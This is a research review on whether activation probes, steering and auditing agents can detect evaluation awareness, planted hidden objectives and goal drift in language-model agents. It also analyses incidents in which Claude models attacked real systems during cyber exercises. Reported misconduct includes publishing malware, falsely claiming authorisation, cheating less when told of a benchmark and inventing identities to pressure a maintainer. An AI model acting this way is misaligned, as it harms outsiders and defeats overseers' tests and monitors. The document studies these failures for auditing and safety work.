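The medians for the four standard contrast directions ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, which is close to chance. The better results are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of ten probes and the best of 22 lens readings after seeing the scores. BBH is also unreliable because its prompts began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the medians of the best probe and the best lens reading fall to 0.53 and 0.66.

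The activations may have contained the information despite these low scores. As with the deception probes, a tool fitted on the section sign might have found it. Training could also have changed how the model represents evaluation, which would put tools built from the original model at a disadvantage. But a developer auditing a real model has no section sign to fit a probe on, so the experiment is a fair test of the tools as developers would use them. It is probably an easy test, since this model relied on conspicuous cues.

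### Directions that steer but don't predict

The contrast direction in the first row of that table predicted the sign on WildChat no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Yet adding it to the activations raised the rate of marked answers there from 15% to 37%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 1%. In Luikham's study of deception, good steering directions also came from a position where a probe performed poorly.

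*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found the same split in other models. The researchers built directions from 16 short prompt pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations better than a random direction did, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the direction's score and whether the model wrote that it was being tested never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

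This may be partly because there was little to predict, since at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. Steering four of the models towards evaluation raised the average rating for spoken awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction can affect what a model writes about being tested. But as with the refusal direction, it may just make certain words more likely. At full strength, the added vector was also as long as an average activation, and some combinations of layer and strength made a model return nothing.

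Steering has less effect when the prompt contains strong cues. On MMLU, Donnelly and colleagues' model still marked 91% of its answers when steered towards deployment, but only 0.1% with one sentence in the system prompt stating that this was not an evaluation. Singh and Chaudhary tried to change their models' classification of 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations. On average, steering changed 27% of the answers, rewording the prompt to remove test-like features changed 48%, and doing both changed about 70%. They measured only what the models answered when asked, not whether the models would also have behaved as they do in real use.

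An auditor could still use steering to look for misbehaviour. If a model refuses to sabotage a project in a test, but sabotages it when the auditor steers its activations towards deployment, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. The auditor would also need to steer in random directions as a control. If steering towards deployment changes nothing, it may have failed to overcome the cues in the prompt.

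### Rates in frontier models

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in much longer interactions. They placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, with coding tools and opportunities to sabotage safety research, and counted how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
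|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

They also tried to separate the two things that could reveal a test, the task and the surroundings. They took logs of their own staff's real coding sessions, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulator. Most models did no better than chance at identifying which of two transcripts came from a test, and the best was right 62% of the time. With the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference. So the simulated tools and users were fairly convincing, and the suspicion came mostly from the tasks. The tasks are harder to fix, because any scenario in which a model could do serious damage is unusual.

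The rates depend on the simulator as well as the model. Souly and colleagues built their simulator on Petri, an open-source tool, and every model they compared mentioned tests less often in their version than in the original Petri. Rates from different set-ups therefore can't be compared directly, and a low rate may mean only that the simulation was convincing.

Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural tests. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that an internal sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. This method applies internal evidence to whole transcripts rather than single questions.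 But as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's choices would have differed without that awareness, or whether they would have been worse.

In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. But short prompts can establish a large effect from one added line well, particularly if someone repeats the experiment with several wordings.

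Reading evaluation awareness from activations in a short context doesn't establish when the model will conclude on its own during a long run that it is being evaluated, or whether that conclusion will be correct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real people it was attacking were simulated.

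## Goal pursuit in agents and in models with planted objectives

Whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test depends on its goal. Developers would like to read that goal from activations, but a goal is harder to read from one prompt than a refusal is, because a refusal is a single output and a goal is a pattern across many choices. Saying that an agent has a certain goal means predicting what it will do in other circumstances, including when something gets in its way.

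Suppose an agent on a grid moves one square to the right, toward both a target and a key. It could be trying to reach the target or collect the key. Moving the key to the left would distinguish these explanations, and putting a wall in front of the target would show whether the agent looks for a way around. Even then, an agent that never reaches the target may be pursuing it but be bad at finding routes.

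Representing a goal, planning towards it and persisting in it are different things. A model represents a goal state if its activations carry information about the outcome, such as where the target is. It plans if it works out later actions before taking the first one. It persists if it keeps choosing actions that serve the goal as the run goes on. A model reading a story about a burglar might represent the burglar's goal, and even predict the burglar's next few moves, without pursuing that goal.

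### A grid world with a known target

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, tests representation and planning in GPT-OSS-20B. At each step, the model receives a text map of a grid showing walls, its position and a target. It reasons briefly and picks one of four moves. The grids are 7 to 15 squares wide, with varying numbers of walls.

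On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and then reached the target.

When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This tendency would not have shown up in tests without a key, which is a good reason to vary the circumstances before attributing a goal to a model.

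The researchers then tried to decode the map from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. A small neural network identified the contents of a square correctly about 70–75% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The network's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the target were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when it used activations from after the reasoning.

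A second decoder predicted up to ten of the model's moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, and for sequences this long the activations from before reasoning worked better. Reasoning seems to shift the model from a rough picture of the whole route towards the immediate choice. A monitor that reads only the final activations might therefore miss a longer plan that was easier to read earlier.

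Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline. Sensible routes rarely double back, so a decoder could beat it by guessing the same move five times.

The team also checked whether the model acted on the map they had decoded. Its moves were optimal on that map 82.5% of the time. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from lacking the goal. However, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and more of the model's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid than on the decoded map.

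Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is a better test of cause. The researchers made pairs of small grids in which moving the agent or the target changed the correct move. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but this is less informative than it sounds, because replacing every layer's activations on the tokens that describe the grid roughly amounts to giving the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the action almost amounts to copying the answer.

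The study supports the claim that the model's activations contain rough information about the target and the next few moves. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information, in the form the decoders read, to choose its actions. The single-layer failures don't show that the model doesn't use the map, because the information may be spread over several layers.

It doesn't test persistence either. Every prompt shows the current grid and repeats the instruction to reach the target, so a model could do just as well by deciding afresh at each step. The researchers had tried a version in which fog hid much of the grid and the prompt included the model's earlier moves. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and towards known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly. Both reasoned mostly about their current position and rarely about what they had already done. The researchers left this version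 for future work, so they never probed the setting most like a long run.

### Audits of planted objectives

In the grid world, the prompt states the goal. A goal acquired in training is harder to study, because nobody can check the answer unless researchers planted the goal. Marks and colleagues planted one in the version of Haiku whose circuit Lindsey and colleagues later traced on short prompts. The model secretly aims to please reward models, and Marks and colleagues asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it.

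*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's planted objective. Sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques in the game, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), so the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence added.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The investigator found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Even at that rate, finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no such objective.

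Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a newer tool that translates activations into English, and tests it on the same kind of Haiku model. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that investigators using this tool without the training data found the planted objective 12–15% of the time, four to five times the baseline. When they had the data, a keyword search revealed the objective in seconds. Internal evidence was therefore most useful when the training data was unavailable. A developer normally has its own training data, but a keyword search works only if someone wrote the objective into it. A goal that emerged from rewards for completing tasks might not appear in any document.

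*AuditBench* compares tools more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
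|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the reply's opening words, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only inputs and outputs. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour through invented documents and used the weaker training against confession. These internal tools made little difference on models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points with the stronger training against confession.

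A tool can make the investigator less successful by sending it after false leads. Models steered towards honesty, for example, often claimed to have faults they didn't. The investigator also missed good clues. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating.

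In one favourable case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. Both tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, so the result supports reading a planted disposition from a limited set of prompts. But the investigator also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits with each of two of the behavioural tools, and it confirmed its suspicion by questioning the model, so it didn't rely on internal evidence alone.

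Some of the behaviours also appear only over several turns. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Activations from a single reply might show enthusiasm, but not that it was increasing. Even when summaries of longer conversations described the increase, the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Most of these behaviours are habits rather than goals. The Haiku model is a better test of goal attribution because, as Anthropic describes it, one hidden motivation drives dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes and asking for tips. An auditor who finds the motivation, rather than just the chocolate habit, can predict behaviours that nobody has seen yet.

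Whether internal tools help also depends on what the model reveals about itself. In *Pando* (2026), prompting the model matched or beat every internal method when the model explained its own behaviour faithfully. Some internal methods helped when the explanations were missing or misleading, which is the case auditors worry about most. The kind of planted objective matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an investigator find racial bias planted in clinical models, but steering made it less successful at finding age bias.

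### Whether planted objectives are easier to find than learned ones

The most impressive short-prompt result on planted training may owe much to how researchers do the planting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with additional training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through each model and through its original version, and calculated

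δ_j = the average, over all texts, of (activation after training − activation before training)

at each of the first five token positions j. They translated these differences into words, and also used them to steer the model.

An AI investigator that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best investigator without the internal results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Five tokens of irrelevant text were enough to reveal something about a model's training, but this was usually its subject, and knowing that a model's training concerned investment doesn't establish what the model will try to achieve.

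The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking a little, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. In their tests on false facts, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text stopped the investigators from reliably identifying even the subject.

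Szablewski and colleagues compared training methods more directly by planting three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in small models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An activation oracle gave the right answer an average of 41.1% of the time for models that had learned the habit directly, 16.3% for models that had learned it by imitating one of those models, and 10.8% for models that had it built into their ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

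Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the habits. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how easily a tool reads them, and researchers can't yet predict these differences well.

These results suggest, but don't establish, that planted objectives are often easier to find than learned ones would be, because learned ones would arise from broad training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefit of internal tools carries over to naturally occurring behaviours. A powerful learned goal that affected most of a model's decisions might also leave more traces than a narrow preference, such as one for submarines. But a developer shouldn't take a 91% success rate on planted training as the chance of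 detecting a goal that nobody planted.

### Goal drift in long runs

An audit may correctly identify a goal that the agent later stops pursuing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pressed for another, such as profit. The main measure is

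drift = φ_baseline − φ_test, or 0 if this is negative,

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the agent invests 80% this way without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

Drift depended heavily on how the prompt worded the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with drift above 0.9 when the prompt simply stated a goal of maximising profit. Adding a few sentences saying that this was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

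Drift was harder to prevent when agents had to switch goals. In another version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step first phase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

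Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies. They conclude that agents copy patterns in their own history. This is plausible, but an agent that copies random text fails to trade at all, which isn't the same as adopting a rival goal. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation also weren't statistically significant.

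Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The newer models kept to a profit goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini again drifted. The researchers then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the model continue for ten more steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and in a harder version with a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

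Part of this inherited drift came from the inherited portfolio. The score at each step is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money.

Suppose a model inherits £80 of the wrong shares and puts £20 of new money into the right ones. Its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100 = 0.8, although its own purchase was correct. In the 32-step version, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use their whole budget. Failing to sell the old shares is a failure to follow the goal, but a milder one than adopting GPT-4o mini's goal.

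Most of the models that drifted in this version had also correctly identified the goal. A probe could therefore have correctly read the goal from their activations and still given false reassurance that they would keep pursuing it.

A more direct test of obedience didn't predict drift well. Menon and colleagues followed the system prompt immediately with a user message that contradicted it, and recorded which one each model obeyed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always obeyed the system prompt, and Qwen3 came next. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, yet they drifted less than Qwen3 in several longer tests.

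In some agents, persistence depends partly on software outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stores the plan. With this store switched off, the agent departed at essentially every step from the plan the full system would have made. This is unsurprising, since it no longer had the plan to consult. No version of the agent completed a level. Still, an auditor who examined only the network in such an agent would miss much of what makes it persist.

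### Replaying a history in one prompt

Replaying GPT-4o mini's history seems to reduce a question about long runs to one about a single prompt. Researchers can sample the next step many times and change one earlier message to see whether it affects that step, as they can with any logged run.

But the prompt isn't short. If the steps were about as long as in Arike and colleagues' experiment, 30 of them would fill roughly 42,000 tokens. Replay also answers only part of the question. For an agent working alone,

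chance of continued drift = chance of producing such a history × chance of continuing it.

Replay measures the second factor, which is how often an agent continues a drifting history once it has one. If an agent produces a drifting history in 1 of 1,000 runs and continues it 80% of the time, 0.08% of runs are affected. If it regularly takes over from a weaker agent, the first factor depends on the weaker agent and could be far higher. The agent could also be more or less likely to continue drifting in a real run than when it is given a borrowed history.

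A model may also respond differently to its own words. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to cutting emissions. The other models usually switched, including the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting. Each model had produced its own history, but the edited prompt made it look as though the model had been disobeying from the start, which would rarely happen in a real run.

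The result for borrowed histories under pressure also rests on a single GPT-4o mini run. In a second environment, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited drift. The effect may therefore depend on the particular history or task.

Researchers could find out how much of the history is necessary by replaying only the last 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps before the handover, with the same portfolio each time. If two steps caused as much drift as 32, they could study the mechanism with prompts of a few thousand tokens. The existing results suggest that two wouldn't be enough, since most models drifted more after the 32-step first phase than after the 16-step one. Qwen3's weights are public, so researchers could also compare its activations after a history that stays faithful to the goal and one that drifts from it. If a probe detected the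 original goal equally well after both, operators couldn't use it to tell that the agent had stopped pursuing that goal.

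## Investigations of long runs that went wrong

Menon and colleagues replayed a run in which an agent had drifted from its goal in a simulated trading task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines more serious runs, in which several Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Researchers questioned the models at different points in these runs, edited what the models had read, and examined their activations. In one experiment, they compared how a model judged a piece of evidence in isolation with how it had judged the same evidence during the run.

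### Seven runs that reached real systems

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours, and together they make up four incidents:

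- Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about action 30 of 1,881. By about action 67, it was settling on a plan to publish a malicious software package in a public repository, and it eventually did so. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new software.
- An unreleased research model lost its practice target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. It decided that the internet it could reach was a complete replica, took neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets, and broke into one. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
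- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its practice target before it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In the most aggressive of four such runs, which lasted 2,074 actions, it downloaded and modified user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic has studied this run in less depth than the others.

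### How the investigators worked

When Anthropic announced the first three incidents in July, it said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based only on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The researchers still read the written reasoning first, and they still trust it and the models' answers most because they have the most experience interpreting them. But they added three other kinds of evidence.

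The first method was to question the model by cutting the log at a chosen action, adding a message, such as a question about whether the targets were real, and sampling its answer. The researchers also resampled edited transcripts, changing something the model had read and letting it continue from there. When the continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

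Finally, they used two tools that turn activations into words. The natural language autoencoder, which auditors had also used to look for Haiku's planted objective, generates a paragraph about each activation. The template lens scores single words. For "perhaps", for example, it averages the activations that come just before that word in a collection of texts, then measures how closely a new activation resembles the average. The score can be high even when the model writes something else.

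### Evidence judged in and out of context

The researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. In 72% of cases its reasoning described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't mention whether the output was real or simulated.

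These figures compare answers to a direct question with spontaneous remarks, and a model can recognise something without remarking on it. But unspoken recognition can't explain most of the gap, because even if the model had recognised as real every output it didn't comment on, the total would be only 28%.

The copies also weren't shown the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. That statement gives a model some reason to treat an ambiguous output as simulated, so part of what Anthropic calls biased reasoning may be misplaced trust in the instructions. The comparison also seems to cover only part of the run, since three cases are 1.1% of about 270 actions and the run had 1,881.

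A similar comparison for the research model is easier to interpret. It covers about 50,000 tokens in which the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real, so the model took a position on 93% of the evidence. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while separate copies counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays.

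Short prompts correctly showed that Mythos 5 is capable of recognizing that most of these outputs come from real systems. But a developer who expected it to do so at action 1,400 of a run would have been badly wrong.

### The same question throughout the run

To get a better-matched series, the researchers paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems.

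| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Soon after it committed to publishing the package (about action 70) | about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | about 60% |
| Action 250 | about 15% |
| From there to about action 870 | 5–25% |
| About action 870 to 1,690, including publication | near 0% |
| After about action 1,690 | about 40%, then 30% |

The model and the subject of the question stayed the same, so most of the change must have come from the text that preceded the question. The trend was also the opposite of what the facts supported, because the model was least willing to acknowledge any impact when outside machines were installing its package.

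Much of the fall happened between actions 170 and 250, and the answers partly recovered near the end, so the number of actions alone doesn't explain it. The changes at about actions 870 and 1,690 coincide with compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose after the second, so the content of the summaries probably mattered more than the length of the run.

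The percentages depend on how and when the researchers asked. When they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. In replays from shortly before the model committed to its plan, it gave an acknowledgement only 10% of the time when asked a similar question. The 88% therefore isn't a reliable measure of what the model thought early on, though the later decline is large enough to take seriously.

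The model rarely changed what it did, even after admitting that its actions might cause harm. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

### Which edits changed the models' actions

A model's answers don't establish what caused its actions, so the researchers also edited the evidence. At action 67, they added technical details that made the internet look more clearly real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-scope actions about 45% of the time. A probe that correctly detected "this might be real" at that point would have been a poor predictor of what the model did next.

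One unambiguous line in a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet, stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The other two models responded to different edits:

| Model | How it described its target | Edit with little effect | Edit that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
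| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Realistic technical details | A line stating that the host was live on the internet |
| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning | A sentence in its reasoning stating that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company included in the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old | An operator's note forbidding access |

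Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. A probe that perfectly detected from the model's activations whether it took a situation to be real could still have missed the false claim of authorisation.

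### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued a course of action mainly because it had already started it. To test this, researchers went to points near where the model had taken harmful actions and inserted a user message reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the point where they let it continue.

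| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The effect is a problem for short tests of obedience, which usually put an instruction right before the choice it is meant to govern. A test like that would have produced the 90% figure.

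The lower figures may not reflect distance alone. The replays seem to have kept the model's original turns after the inserted reminder, so the edited log showed the model ignoring an instruction up to three times. That record could affect its next step as much as the distance does. It would also be uncommon in practice, because the model would have stopped immediately in 90% of runs if someone had really sent the reminder.

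More often, an agent is given a rule at the start of a task and follows it for hours before having any reason to break it. The experiment doesn't cover this case. Researchers could test it by putting the same rule in the original prompt and replaying the whole run, which would take much more compute than running three turns.

Resampling also showed that the research model's decision to stop was unusual. In the original run, the model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Someone reading the log would probably have concluded that the model respects real companies once it notices them. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would eventually have stopped in most runs. If successive stretches of ten actions were independent, it would stop within 200 actions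 about two-thirds of the time, but if they were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

### What the activations added

Both interpretability tools found hints of doubt that Mythos 5 didn't write down. In sentences that called the environment simulated, template-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The natural language autoencoder gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model called the environment simulated, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt.

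Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. Natural language autoencoders can produce false statements, and the template lens only scores single words, and those scores are hard to interpret. The researchers give more weight to a reading when both tools indicate the same concept.

The 19% is also hard to interpret without a comparison rate, such as how often the signal appears when the environment really is simulated. The word "real" may mean less than it seems to. In one example, the autoencoder's description was that a real payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page wasn't an error message. The template lens relies on averages from ordinary text, so using it on action 1,400 assumes that an activation resembling the usual lead-up to "perhaps" still indicates doubt. Lampinen and colleagues found that assumptions of this kind can fail within a few turns.

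The researchers also looked for signs that the model was inventing excuses. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) produced a stable signal of rationalisation. For example, the autoencoder described one argument as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may merely summarise the text.

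The research model provides a partial control. It often said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on, and 10 of 210 such answers had the rationalisation signal. Answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop had no reliable signal. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers were in this second group. If the group was only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a signal that occurs in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

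None of these measurements involved changing an activation, so they don't establish that any hidden doubt affected the model's actions. Researchers could test this with the edited transcripts. Since realistic details greatly increased how often Mythos 5 said its target might be real, a tool that reads this judgement should give different readings for the edited and unedited versions. Researchers could then ablate the difference and see whether the model's words or actions change.

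Activations were more useful for the simpler question of whether the agents were hacking. Anthropic ran the hacking probes from its cyber classifiers on the agents' actions without the instructions. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main runs, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But a capture-the-flag exercise consists of hacking, and the probes also flagged many turns before the agents reached the internet. They could detect an attack deep into a long run, but not whether the agent had permission to carry it out.

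A language model that read the logs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the targets as simulated on the basis of the written reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a separate case in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

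Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the deception served its task, so this looks like a clearer case of spontaneous strategic deception than most laboratory examples. The labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described still applies. If the model thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it may have been playing a game rather than trying to mislead a person. UK AISI said in August that its evidence on this was mixed.

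Järviniemi and colleagues edited the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In a separate branch, they asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

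In a wider comparison, six of the seven models also attacked in some replays while saying, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, as three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

These replays support studying a late step through a short reconstruction, because the attack continued even when a summary of a few pages replaced a much longer history. The summary was far from neutral, though, since it contained a ranked list of the attack's next steps. It had also originally called the real people "personas", but Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such labels before running their experiments, so the labels can't have been necessary for the attack to continue. The list may have been, and removing it would be an easy test.

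The team also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in 25 replays that used all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid reasons for this. One was that the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one. Another model rated the new tool results as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, and as evidence for a link in only one. The change in Mythos 5's answers resembles the decline in Anthropic's series, but it took at most 50 turns and appeared across repeated runs from the same starting point.

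To find out whether the attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack an outsider to complete a cyber challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for four other models. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked. The newer Claude models raised the possibility far more often, so their lower attack rates may partly reflect evaluation awareness. The researchers relied on the models' reasoning and answers to assess evaluation awareness and did not use a probe for it.

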